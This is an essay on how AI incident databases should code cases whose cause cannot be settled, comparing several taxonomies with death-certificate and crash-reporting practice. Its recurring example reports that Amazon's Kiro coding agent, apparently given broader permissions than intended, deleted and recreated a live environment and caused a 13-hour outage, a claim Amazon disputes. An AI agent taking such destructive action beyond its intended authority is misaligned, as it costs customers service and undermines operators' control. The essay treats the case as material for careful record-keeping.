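# When AI Incident Records Should Say "Undetermined"

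## What incident records attribute, and why some cases cannot be settled

An AI incident database collects events in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or a near miss. Editors write a short record of each event, with fields such as the date, the system, its maker and the people harmed. Researchers and regulators then count and compare the records to learn what goes wrong most often and what might prevent it. For many events, the public evidence does not show what failed, who was responsible or whether anyone meant the harm. The editor can then enter the most likely answer, leave the field empty, or enter the code "undetermined", meaning that someone looked into the question and could not settle it. US death certificates have carried such a code for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when officials have no way to record doubt and when they record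 it too freely.

### A disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro can act on a system by itself as well as suggest code, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

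Amazon said the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the changes did not need the second approval AWS would normally require. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for such access.

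Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public, hand-curated archive, filed the event as *Incident 1442* (2026). Most fields were easy to fill in. The editors listed AWS as both the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use), and Kiro and Cost Explorer as the systems. They entered the date as 15 December and marked it as approximate, since the press gave only the middle of the month. Nobody disputes that an AI tool was in use, but Amazon called its involvement a coincidence.

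The identity of the harmed party is less certain. The editors listed AWS customers, but Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Under the current rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), an outage counts as an AI incident only if it had a documented consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience. That version came out six months after the editors added the record, so they cannot be faulted for not applying it, but under its rules the harm itself is open to question.

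Nobody outside Amazon can fill in the cause with confidence. The editors handled this in the wording of the record, where the title has Kiro "reportedly implicated" and the description gives Amazon's denial next to the allegation. That is a fair account for anyone who reads the page, but the word "reportedly" is little help to someone who downloads the whole database to count outages caused by AI agents.

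The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify incidents, and it classified the same event differently. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes the system's "malfunction directly causing operational harm". The summary above it mentions that Amazon blamed user error, so the model's classification favoured one side of a dispute that was included in the record. The model also called Kiro's changes unauthorised, which fits neither account well, since the newspaper's sources said engineers allowed the changes and Amazon said the permissions were too broad. This is a best-guess code, meaning that the most likely answer is entered however weak the evidence.

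### Records, reports and the people who code them

The AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" matters because the editors collect public claims and, as Atherton and McGregor put it, the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The official definitions that the EU and the OECD published in 2024 are stricter about harm, requiring identifiable harm to people, rights, property or the environment.

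A record is the database's account of an event, based on reports such as news articles, court filings, regulators' notices or company statements. Editors treat reports as evidence and attach as many as they find to a single record. The Kiro record started with one report, an article in The Verge, and the later page, AI Incident Database's *Kiro*, lists five. More reports need not mean more evidence, because several can rely on the same sources. The articles in The Verge, The Decoder and the trade site TechRadar all pass on Amazon's denial and the Financial Times's story, which relies on four anonymous people.

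Researchers make records comparable by applying a taxonomy, a fixed set of questions with permitted answers. Each permitted answer is a code, and the person or language model that assigns it is a coder. Attribution is the part of coding that links an incident to a particular system, cause, responsible party or intent. It is harder than coding the date or the industry, and people care much more about the result.

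Who codes the incidents varies. At the AI Incident Database, human editors write the record. They prefer a primary public document such as a court filing or recall notice, then independent reporting with clear sources, and use a firsthand social media post only when nothing else exists. Other groups have then applied their own taxonomies to part of the collection. When the database held more than 750 incidents, a taxonomy of harms covered 214 and a taxonomy of technical causes covered 188. The OECD's monitor draws on the organization's scans of 150,000 news sources. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a small language model that discards unrelated events and a larger one that uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident or a hazard.

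These coders normally work from what others have published. They don't visit scenes, interview witnesses or inspect systems, and this limits what they can know. Yet people expect a lot from their records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeat harms, finding new risks, evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports. For most of these purposes, it matters whether Kiro or the permissions caused the Cost Explorer outage.

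### Where the evidence runs out

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by five people who edit or study the database, is the most direct account of this problem. It distinguishes facts that exist but that the editor cannot get from facts that nobody can get any more.

When a case cannot be settled, the reason is usually that the relevant facts are undisclosed. Editors work from public material, and companies seldom publish a system's configuration or the number of people it affected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon wrote an internal report on the Cost Explorer outage but never released it. That report, together with Kiro's command history and the permission settings, would probably settle most of the disputed points, including whether Kiro asked anyone before deleting the environment.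 Amazon's public statement describes only Kiro's default behaviour.

Some cases cannot be settled because the deployer's logs never captured the relevant inputs and outputs, or because someone corrupted or destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because companies cannot report information they did not keep.

Customers also adapt general models to their own uses and connect them to other software, so the developer may not know what was running when the harm occurred. Makers update products without renaming them, so an investigator who later tries to reproduce a failure may be testing a different model. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. Incidents that unfold over months can involve several versions, each with its own faults.

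To say that a system caused a harm is to say that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. Paeth and colleagues include this among the things that may be impossible to know. Every causal claim depends on such a comparison, but coders settle most of them without trouble, as when a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist. Causation is hard to settle when a person or another program might well have done the same thing.

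The Kiro outage is one such case. Atherton and McGregor's working test is whether the specific harm would probably have occurred, in substantially the same way, without the system. Amazon's remark that any tool could have run into the same problem does not meet this test, because it addresses only what was possible. The answer depends on what the engineer would have done by hand that day. If the Financial Times's sources are right, and the engineer would have chosen a gentler fix, then the outage would not have happened without Kiro. On Amazon's account, it also would not have happened without the misconfigured role. Both can be true, and part of the dispute is over which of the two necessary conditions to call the cause.

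That part of the disagreement would remain even if every log were released. It belongs with the problems that Paeth and colleagues trace to how databases define incidents. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Children went into foster care as a result, so it is unclear when the incident ended. It is also unclear whether to count one incident or one for each family. Better evidence would help only a little here, because the questions themselves need better framing. A coder who answers a badly framed question with "undetermined" hides the flaw in the taxonomy.

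### How death certificates handle doubt

American officials have faced a similar task for more than a century. When someone dies, a physician, medical examiner or coroner acts as certifier and completes the medical part of the death certificate. Medical examiners and coroners investigate violent, sudden or unexplained deaths. Some states allow coroners who have no medical training.

The certifier records both a cause and a manner of death. The cause is the disease or injury that began the fatal sequence of events, and the manner describes the circumstances in which it arose. *Death Certification and Surveillance* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on unexplained deaths of children, gives the example of a man shot in the chest by another person, where the cause is a gunshot wound and the manner is homicide. Sometimes only one of the two is clear. For example, a laboratory can establish that a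 drug killed someone without showing whether that person meant to die.

In most states the options for manner of death are natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined, which the standard form words as "could not be determined". In 2002 the National Association of Medical Examiners, the certifiers' professional body, adopted *A Guide For Manner of Death Classification* (Hanzlick, Hunsaker and Davis, 2002) as guidance on choosing among them. The guide reserves "undetermined" for deaths where, after thorough consideration of all available information, the case for one manner is no more compelling than the case for another. It includes a scale of certainty, and different manners require different degrees of it. It also uses the same kind of test as the AI editors, asking whether the person would have died at that moment but for the injury.

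Public health officials added manner of death to the standard death certificate in 1910, mainly to help nosologists, the specialists who turn written causes of death into numerical codes for statistics. It is largely an American category, and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases does not address it directly. Hanzlick and colleagues insist that the entry is the certifier's opinion, that it does not bind a court and that certifiers may amend it when they get relevant new information. "Homicide" on a certificate means that someone died through another person's deliberate act, and it does not imply a crime. An AI incident database should treat its codes in much the same way, since readers can easily mistake a code such as "malfunction" for a finding of liability.

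The comparison with death certification has limits. Certifiers can order an autopsy, and virtually every death gets a certificate, whereas coders of AI incidents see only what reached the public and cannot demand more. A certifier should investigate before recording a death as "undetermined", but a coder may record an AI incident that way after reading two articles. The code is less useful if readers can't tell whether anyone investigated.

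### Three ways to code a case that will not settle

Assigning the best guess is more defensible than its critics tend to allow. A coder who has read everything available will often be right, and an honest guess gives readers information that they would lose if the coder declined to answer. People who set priorities also need totals they can rank. Leaving out the unsettled cases requires an assumption too, because if companies disclose least when their own system was at fault, a count of settled cases alone will understate AI failures. Automation makes this approach more attractive. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* argues for using language models because they can put thousands of old and new records into one consistent structure. In a milder version of the approach, the taxonomy of technical causes mentioned above lets coders mark an answer as "known" or "potential",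 so that later users can exclude the guesses.

Without such a mark, readers cannot tell a guess from a finding. *Death Certification and Surveillance* opens with the parents of Alex, who died without warning at 22 months. The medical examiner certified the cause as pneumonia. When the parents met him, he said that his findings were minimal, that he did not understand why she had died, and that he was compelled to "write something". More than ten years later, they were still upset that the record did not show her death as unexplained. They also complained that nobody can direct money at unexplained deaths without knowing how many there are.

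Careful editors like to leave a field blank because a blank asserts nothing. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create entries such as "Unknown Actor" and to use a broader class that the evidence supports, such as "scammers". If even the role is uncertain, the editor leaves the specific name out. This is sound for lists of developers and deployers, where "Unknown" would group unrelated incidents as if one company had caused them all, distorting every count of who did what. The argument is weaker for a question such as whether the AI system caused the outage, because "undetermined" is an answer to that question and names no one. A blank there could mean that nobody looked, that the sources did not address the question, or that someone looked hard and could not tell. Editors can explain the blank in a note, but notes are hard to tally.

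Recording "undetermined" shows that someone tried to find the cause. Researchers can then count the unsettled cases, see whether they cluster around particular companies or kinds of system, and return to them when a lawsuit or regulator uncovers documents. Supporters also say it is the most truthful entry in such cases. *Death Certification and Surveillance* takes this position on children's deaths that remain unexplained after full investigation.

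The code has drawbacks. It lets a busy coder avoid deciding. It can also hurt people. A 2004 British report found that the similar term "unascertained" had acquired a stigma because families and others took it to mean that the death was suspicious. With AI incidents, by contrast, companies may prefer the code. A company that expects an unwelcome finding has some reason to withhold its logs if doing so will lead to a finding of "undetermined".

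## Separating the questions and choosing the codes

A coder who marks a whole incident "undetermined" usually discards answers that nobody disputes. Attribution covers at least five questions: whether AI was involved, which system was involved and who developed it, whether the system contributed to the harm, what failed technically, and whether anyone intended the harm. The evidence often answers all but one of these, so coders should record an answer to each separately.

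### One arrest, five questions

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The arrest is Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database. Pittaras and McGregor use it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* to show how annotators can infer technical causes from press reports.

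AI was clearly involved, since Facebook translated posts by machine. The developer is also clear, because Facebook built and ran the translator. The exact model is less certain. One journalist mentioned that the company had announced a switch to neural networks that August, and the timing makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the new system handled the post.

The translation also contributed to the harm. It meets the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, because a correct translation would have given the police no reason to make the arrest. Their trust in the translation was also necessary, since anyone who read Arabic could have corrected it. Facebook's system still counts as a contributor, because Atherton and McGregor require only that a system played an important role in the chain of events and say it need not be the sole or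 dominant cause.

It is much harder to say what failed inside the translator. One journalist attributed the error to a "software malfunction", and press reports also mention that Arabic's many dialects make machine translation difficult. Pittaras and McGregor compared the case with two others, one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and one in which a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. They identified two likely causes, limited training data and distributional bias, where a system reproduces skews in its training text. Both are reasonable guesses, but only someone with access to Facebook's model and data could confirm either, so I expect a careful coder would enter "undetermined" and put the two candidates in a note.

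A taxonomy has to say whose intent it covers and towards which harm, or two coders will give opposite answers to the same facts. In this case, nobody alleged that Facebook wanted the man in custody, but the police, though mistaken about the post, did mean to arrest him.

### Any of the five can be the open one

In the Facebook case, the technical cause is undetermined. In other cases, an editor may know who posted a damaging video of a politician and who suffered from it, but not whether the video is synthetic. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI made something, and they want editors to attribute the finding to its source. In a phone scam with a cloned voice, the intent is plain but the cloning tool is often unknown. In the Cost Explorer outage, everyone agrees on the tool and its maker but not on whether the tool contributed.

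The answers constrain each other. A coder cannot hold that a system contributed to a harm while doubting that AI was involved at all, and if the coder has established that no AI was involved, the other four questions do not arise. But a coder who is unsure whether AI was involved can still have firm knowledge of the system. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving vehicles with driving automation. As of June 2025, its data dictionary, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, had one field for whether the car was equipped with an automated driving system and another for whether any such system was running before the crash. The reporting company could enter "Unknown, see Narrative" for either. A manufacturer can answer the first from its build records and still not know the answer to the second.

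Atherton and McGregor make the but-for test part of the decision to admit an event to the database. If editors applied it strictly, contribution could never be coded "undetermined", because every unsettled case would either be left out or be recorded as settled. But their definition of an incident rests on an alleged harm, so editors could admit an event on a credible allegation and leave coders to judge contribution afterwards from the evidence. That would fit the guide's requirement that an editor be able to express uncertainty without turning the record into speculation. It would also mean accepting records in which AI may turn out to have played no part, but the guide already tells editors to reclassify or remove those when support for the AI claim collapses.

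### What the but-for test compares

The but-for test can be hard to apply because a coder has to say what would have happened instead. Atherton and McGregor word it in two ways. The editor imagines the event without the AI system in the short version, and without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority" in the longer one. The two versions give the same answer for most incidents, but different answers when the harm arose from something the system failed to do.

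Suppose a self-driving car does not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at night, and she is killed. She would have lived if the car had braked, but a human driver might well have hit her too. An engineer fixing the car needs the first comparison, and an official deciding whether to allow such cars on the road needs the second. Both are valid, but readers can't interpret a coder's answer unless the coder says which comparison it rests on.

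The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has a third wording. Under the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators enter "yes" when they can tie the outcome directly to the technology's behavior and the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had behaved differently. This is the engineer's comparison with a lower bar, because "may not have occurred" is much easier to satisfy than "probably would not have".

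The test sometimes gives a strange answer even when every fact is known. Suppose a benefits office runs two fraud models, a flag from either one stops a family's payments, and both flag the same innocent family. Removing just one model would not have kept the payments going, so under the test neither model caused the harm. No evidence is missing, so the coder should not choose "undetermined". It makes more sense to treat the two models as one system and ask what would have happened without it. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to allow this, since it can include a whole organisational workflow.

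### How existing taxonomies record doubt

Under CSET's definition of AI harm, given in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an entity must have experienced a harm event or issue, and the harm must be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. All of these elements must be present, so if one is unsettled, the overall finding is too. Two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review.

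CSET annotators can express doubt with several codes, which do not all mean the same thing. When asked whether an incident involves an AI system, they choose "maybe" if they can't tell whether the technology is AI or an automated system following fixed rules. The doubt is often about the definition of AI, so an annotator could know exactly how the software worked and still choose "maybe". When asked whether the system had been deployed or sold, they also use "maybe" for a lack of information, so a count of "maybes" across fields combines different kinds of doubt.

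The causal field has a similar weakness at the other end of the scale. "No" means that the annotator cannot link the technology's behaviour to the harm, and "maybe" means that the link is unclear. An annotator who finds no evidence either way could justify either answer. "No" should mean that the evidence suggests there was no link.

CSET does some things well. An annotator who codes the level of tangible harm as unclear, or leaves it blank, must briefly explain why. For discrimination, annotators enter "yes" only on clear evidence, enter "unsure" when accounts conflict, and may not infer discrimination from expectation alone. Annotators can estimate the month or year of an incident if the sources give a basis for it, and a separate field marks the date as an estimate. But the instructions on input data are muddled, because CSET both suggests "unclear" as an entry and tells annotators who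 remain unsure to record nothing.

Public information also supports some fields much better than others. In its instructions, CSET warns annotators that they will probably lack the information to complete the field on an AI system's tools and methods, and tells them to enter "unclear" if so. In the AI Incident Database's chart of sectors, only one of 268 entries is "unclear". A database that published a single rate of uncertainty for all its fields would hide this difference.

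The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the fields where the public record is weakest. Pittaras and McGregor have annotators start with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotators then propose likely methods, drawing on their own technical knowledge and the methods recorded for earlier incidents with the same goal. They do the same for causes of failure. They support every label with passages from the reports and written reasoning, and mark it "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if they have above-average certainty. After labeling roughly the first 12% of the database, annotators had marked about half the labels "known" and half "potential".

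Of these designs, this one marks guesses most clearly, and the written reasoning lets a later reader check each guess. But it is partly circular. If annotators mark "limited training data" as potential in one translation incident, that label becomes part of the evidence for using it in the next. After a few rounds, the pattern may look like a finding, although nobody has inspected any of the translation systems. Researchers could reduce the problem by letting only "known" labels inform later cases, though they would then have far fewer precedents to work from.

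GMF annotators also have no label to enter when they search for a cause and find none likely enough to count as "potential". Paeth and colleagues point out that the taxonomy does not suit incidents in which the technology worked as intended, such as many deepfakes. A missing failure label can therefore mean that nobody has annotated the record, that the incident involved no technical failure, or that an expert looked hard and could not identify a likely cause.

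The MIT causal taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers extracted from published sources. It has three fields: the entity that caused the risk, the intent, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each has two substantive options and "other". Simon Mylius applied the taxonomy automatically to the AI Incident Database, whose *MIT* page gives the results for 988 incidents. Under intent, 560 are unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 "other". Under entity, 699 are attributed to AI, 281 to humans and eight to "other".

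For entity, "Other" here applies when the cause is neither a human nor an AI, or when it is ambiguous. For intent, it applies when the source doesn't specify any, or when the risk could arise both intentionally and unintentionally. A reader can't tell which of these applied to the 12 incidents. The figure is also suspiciously low. A small number is plausible for intent, because scams and deepfakes make up a good part of the database and their intent is obvious. It is harder to believe that only eight of 988 incidents had a main cause that was ambiguous or neither human nor AI. The count may be low because the options were written to describe risks in the literature, where an author usually presents someone or something as the cause. A classifier given a news story about an incident will find a presented cause there too.

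Uncertainty about an incident can be lost when people submit reports, as well as in databases. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe a format that the OECD hopes governments will share. They gathered 88 possible fields from four existing sources, kept ten that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 more. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: the title, the description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident.

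No list of options in the framework includes "unknown". This matters little for the title or description, which submitters write in their own words, but it matters more for severity, type of harm and the system's relation to the incident, where they choose from a list and the only alternative is "other", with an explanation. The options for the system's relation are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with legal frameworks. Someone who knows only that an AI tool was running has to choose a causal claim or write a note under "other".

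In the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon's account fits "human error", which includes incorrect system configuration by an operator, while the account from the Financial Times's sources fits "direct cause". A submitter may tick both, since Perset and colleagues say that the links can overlap, but most readers would then assume that both were true. The optional tick boxes are also ambiguous. If the box linking an incident to the system's training data is unticked, there may have been no link, the submitter may not have known, or the submitter may have skipped the box.

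The framework does make the system's name, version and developer and the date of the incident optional, so submitters don't have to guess at the details they are least likely to know. It also lets national authorities adapt their forms, so a regulator could add "not known" to the three mandatory lists. But the regulator would then have to convert that answer to "other" whenever it shared data with a country that had not done the same, so it would be better for the OECD to add the option for everyone.

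The four designs compare as follows on the five questions.

| Question | CSET | GMF | MIT causal taxonomy | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Yes, no or "maybe" | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Which system and developer? | Free description of the system; "unclear" for methods | Labels for methods, "known" or "potential" | No field | Optional free text |
| Did it contribute? | Yes, no or "maybe" | Assumed | Main cause is AI, human or "other" | Mandatory list ending in "other" |
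| What failed technically? | No dedicated field | Labels for causes, "known" or "potential" | No field | Optional tick boxes for model and training data |
| Was the harm intended? | Field on intended harm; no instruction for doubtful cases | No field | Intentional, unintentional or "other" | Optional tick box for unintended or wrongful use |

### Codes for an open question

Most of these problems arise because "maybe", "other" and the blank each stand for several situations that a later reader would want to treat differently. The table below separates six of these situations.

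| Code | When a coder uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | The coder looked into the question, and the available evidence does not settle it | The technical cause of the "good morning" mistranslation |
| Pending | A named person or body is still looking into it | A carmaker has reported a crash and is waiting to retrieve the vehicle's log |
| Not reported | The coder read the sources, and they do not address the question | A court criticises a filing with invented citations, and no source names the AI tool |
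| Not applicable | The question does not arise in this incident | The technical failure in a scam where the voice-cloning tool worked as designed |
| Other | The coder knows the answer, and the list does not include it | A burst pipe stopped a hospital's AI server, and the form offers only "AI" and "human" as causes |
| Disputed | Identified parties give incompatible accounts, and the evidence does not decide between them | Whether Kiro or the misconfigured role caused the Cost Explorer outage |

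Coders are most likely to confuse "not reported" with "undetermined". The difference is whether the sources contain any evidence on the question. If three articles never mention the tool, the code is "not reported", but if they blame different tools and the coder has no way to decide between them, it is "undetermined". When a record has many "not reported" codes, the database's editors can also see where more reading might help, whereas many "undetermined" codes suggest that they need a document nobody has published.

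Coders should use "disputed" only when a company's denial includes a rival account of the facts and the evidence doesn't rule out either account. Otherwise, any company could change the code by issuing a press release. Amazon's statement qualifies because it gives a specific alternative explanation, the misconfigured role. If the vehicle log shows that driver assistance was on and the manufacturer says only that it was not at fault, the coder should record that the system was on and mention the denial in the description. Some databases may prefer to make "disputed" a separate flag, since a case can be both disputed and undetermined. That is tidier in principle, but it would require coders to make one more decision for every field.

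Drug-safety assessors have long made a distinction like the one between pending and undetermined. They can rate the link between a drug and a suspected reaction on the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. Its ratings run from "certain" to "unlikely", with two more categories outside that range. In the version published by HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, "conditional" applies when a proper assessment needs more data or someone is still examining additional data. "Unassessable" applies when the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement it.

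A case can stay on the scale even when a fact is missing. For example, an assessor can rate a link as "possible" when information about what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug is absent or unclear. Coders of AI incidents should follow the same practice. Almost every record lacks something, so the coder has to ask whether the missing fact would change the answer.

The WHO-UMC distinction does not transfer perfectly to AI incidents, because it depends on whether more information can still come, and coders often can't tell. Amazon's internal report on the outage exists, so "unassessable" would be too strong, but nobody outside Amazon is examining it, so "pending" would be misleading. The code "undetermined" should cover evidence that is out of reach as well as evidence that is permanently lost. If the coder knows of a document that would settle the matter, the record should name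 it.

NHTSA's crash data provide a model for keeping the other codes apart. When companies reported who was responsible for operating the vehicle, they could choose "None", meaning that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving, "Other, see Narrative", or "Unknown". These correspond closely to a negative answer, an answer missing from the list, and no answer. NHTSA also placed a separate column beside many fields to mark unknown values. For example, the column beside a vehicle's mileage contained "Y" if the company had reported the mileage as unknown. The field on other companies that might report the same crash had separate columns for "unknown" and "not applicable".

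NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company must report a crash whether or not it has verified the facts, and must update the report when it receives new information, but has no duty to seek more. So even under this arrangement, "unknown" may mean either that the company checked the log and found nothing or that it is passing on a customer's complaint. The six codes above would distinguish these cases if companies filled them in honestly.

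### Names, broader classes and blanks

The AI Incident Database's rule against "Unknown" entries seems to conflict with recording "Undetermined". Before publishing a record, editors check that it contains no routine "Unknown" tags. Atherton and McGregor also rank generic "Unknown", "None" and "Unspecified" entries as the first thing to clean up in old records, ahead of duplicate companies and products listed as companies.

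Such entries distort the counts because the fields for developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems all draw on one registry of names. Each name has a page showing how many incidents it appears in and which other names appear with it. "Unknown" would soon look like one of the developers with the most incidents, connected to hundreds of companies.

When a name is missing, editors enter the narrowest class that the sources support. If nobody has identified the tool that drafted a defective court filing, the editor can still enter "AI-assisted legal drafting systems". A fake recording goes under "synthetic voice/audio generation", and the editor adds "voice cloning technology" only if the source establishes that someone imitated a particular voice. If a source establishes the type of technology but not the company, the editor can enter "generative AI developers".

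Using a broader class is good practice, and it should come before any use of "undetermined". It records what the evidence does show and discourages guessing. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against using a tool's visual style or market share to infer that OpenAI or Google made it. The same approach can work for technical causes. In the Facebook case, "translation error" is certain and "limited training data" is a guess, so a two-level taxonomy would let the coder settle the upper level and leave only the lower one undetermined. The approach cannot help with a yes-or-no question, because any class that covered both "contributed" and "did not contribute" would be uninformative.

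When even the role is uncertain, no class fits either, and the resulting blank does not show whether anyone looked. This is a practical concern in this database because Atherton and McGregor ask for system tags on new incidents when the evidence supports them, but do not require editors who revise an older record for another reason to research its missing tags. The exemption sensibly protects volunteers' time. However, it means that an empty system field on an older record may well be one that nobody has tried to fill, while one on a new record probably reflects a failed search, and the two look identical in the downloaded data.

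Notes only partly solve this problem. The guide includes a template for attributing AI involvement to a given source and stating that nobody has publicly identified the specific model or developer, but editors are supposed to use notes sparingly. A broader class on its own can be as ambiguous as a blank. If a record lists "chatbot developers" without a company name, the company may be unknown or the editor may have forgotten to add it.

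Recording the status of each answer in a separate column can satisfy both sides. The developer field would contain only real names and supported classes, which would keep "Unknown" out of the registry and the rankings. A status field beside it would show "undetermined", "not reported" or "pending". NHTSA did this with mileage. The main drawback is the extra work, because every field would need two entries and the CSET taxonomy already has 70 criteria by the OECD's count. A small database might reasonably limit the status column to the five attribution questions.

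### Asking something the evidence can answer

Before settling for "undetermined", the designers of a taxonomy can consider changing the question. The US crash-reporting order is the clearest example. People want to know whether driver assistance caused a crash, but answering that would require reconstructing every case, and the order was meant to help the regulator quickly identify which crashes deserve a closer look.

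NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) therefore relies on a different question. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The rule covers both fully automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car can steer and control its speed at the same time but the driver must stay attentive. It also covers attempts to switch the system on that the car rejected. A company can use a timestamped log to determine whether the system was engaged, without deciding who was to blame.

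The 30-second window also closes a loophole. If the order applied only to systems running at the moment of impact, a system that handed control back to the driver one second earlier would be left out of the data.

The drawback of the new question is that "engaged" does not mean "responsible". A crash can meet the definition if a truck hits a car from behind while it waits at a red light with its automation on, while a crash does not meet it if the driver grew inattentive during an hour of assisted driving and then switched the system off 40 seconds before impact. Treating the count as a list of crashes caused by automation will therefore wrongly include some crashes and miss others. The answer is useful only if the field's name continues to refer to engagement and not responsibility.

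Some cases still stay open. NHTSA explains that many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was engaged, and that their manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company with better data collection may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. But the remaining unknowns now come from missing records, which a regulator can act on. Under the NHTSA order, a company that can't answer a question must give the reason, and if it later receives materially different information about whether the system was engaged, it must update its report by the 15th of the following month. Companies that do not respond fully and truthfully risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A public archive's editors have no such powers. They can reduce the number of open cases by choosing questions well, but they can't force anyone to look at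 a log.

CSET made a similar change to its question about victims. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators enter "yes" if it is theoretically possible to specify and identify the person or organisation that suffered the harm, even if that information is not in the sources. For example, an annotator can say with confidence that a robot injured a particular worker even if no newspaper printed the worker's name.

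Editors could treat the Cost Explorer outage the same way. Whether Kiro caused it is disputed and may remain so, but a coder could ask whether an AI tool was changing the affected system when the outage began. The Financial Times's sources say it was, and Amazon seems to concede this by calling the tool's involvement a coincidence. The coder could also ask whether the tool had wider permissions than intended, which Amazon essentially accepts. Another question is whether the change needed a second person's approval, and the newspaper reported that it did not. The coder would enter "not reported" for whether Kiro asked anyone before it deleted the environment.

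These answers would help someone who wants to prevent the next outage, perhaps more than a verdict on the cause would, but they answer other questions. The contribution field should stay in the record with its "disputed" code, because if a taxonomy dropped unsettled questions, readers would think nobody had raised them.

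## How sure a coder must be before assigning a cause

Two coders who agree on every fact of an incident can still enter different codes if one records a cause that is only slightly more likely than its rival and the other wants to be nearly certain. A database can prevent this by setting an evidence threshold, meaning how probable a cause must be before a coder may assign it. Among the AI taxonomies compared above, GMF comes closest to having one. Its annotators need "above-average" certainty to mark a cause as potential, but GMF doesn't specify how far above average. Death certifiers have attached percentages to their terms for certainty, and the UK's highest court has had to choose between two thresholds for finding that a death was a suicide.

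### The certainty scale for manner of death

Hanzlick and colleagues define "undetermined" by comparing the case for one manner of death with the case for the others, but their scale of certainty uses percentages, which they offer as working figures.

| Degree of certainty | Rough figure | Use for manner of death |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Below 50% | No manner assigned |
| Reasonable medical or investigative probability | Above 50% | Enough in many cases |
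| Preponderance of evidence | About 70% or more | Suicide |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 90% or more | Homicide, where law or prudence calls for it |
| Beyond any reasonable doubt | Essentially 100% | Seldom required |
| Beyond any doubt | 100% | Unattainable, according to one reviewer |

Supporters of a higher bar for suicide argue that 51% certainty barely exceeds chance, and they cite case law in some states. They prefer "accident" or "undetermined" when a finding of suicide would be little more than an informed guess.

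The definition and the scale can lead to different entries when there are more than two candidates. Suppose the evidence makes a death 45% likely to be an accident, 35% likely to be a suicide and 20% likely to be a homicide. A certifier following the definition would enter "accident" because it is more likely than either alternative, but one following the scale would enter "undetermined" because no candidate reaches 50%.

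When the association put a draft out for comment in 2001, reviewers disputed the percentages too. One objected that "preponderance" means anything over 50%, as it does in a civil court. Hanzlick and colleagues agreed about civil courts but kept their 70%. Another reviewer would certify homicide only if there was no other reasonable possibility. When homicide was just more likely than not, this reviewer entered "undetermined" or, rarely, certified homicide with a comment that the evidence met only the civil standard. For suicide, this reviewer thought the civil standard was sufficient but in practice wanted "way more likely than not" to avoid complaints from families.

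Two certifiers who both think they are applying a preponderance test may be using thresholds 20 percentage points apart. Anyone who writes a threshold for AI incidents should therefore state it as a number as well as in words.

The 2002 figures remain the National Association of Medical Examiners' published guidance. The association's *Death Certification* page lists that guide and no later edition. A revision may be coming, because *NAME Committees* (2025) and the association's 2026 list both include a Manner of Death Guide committee chaired by Kathryn Pinneri.

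### England lowers its bar for suicide

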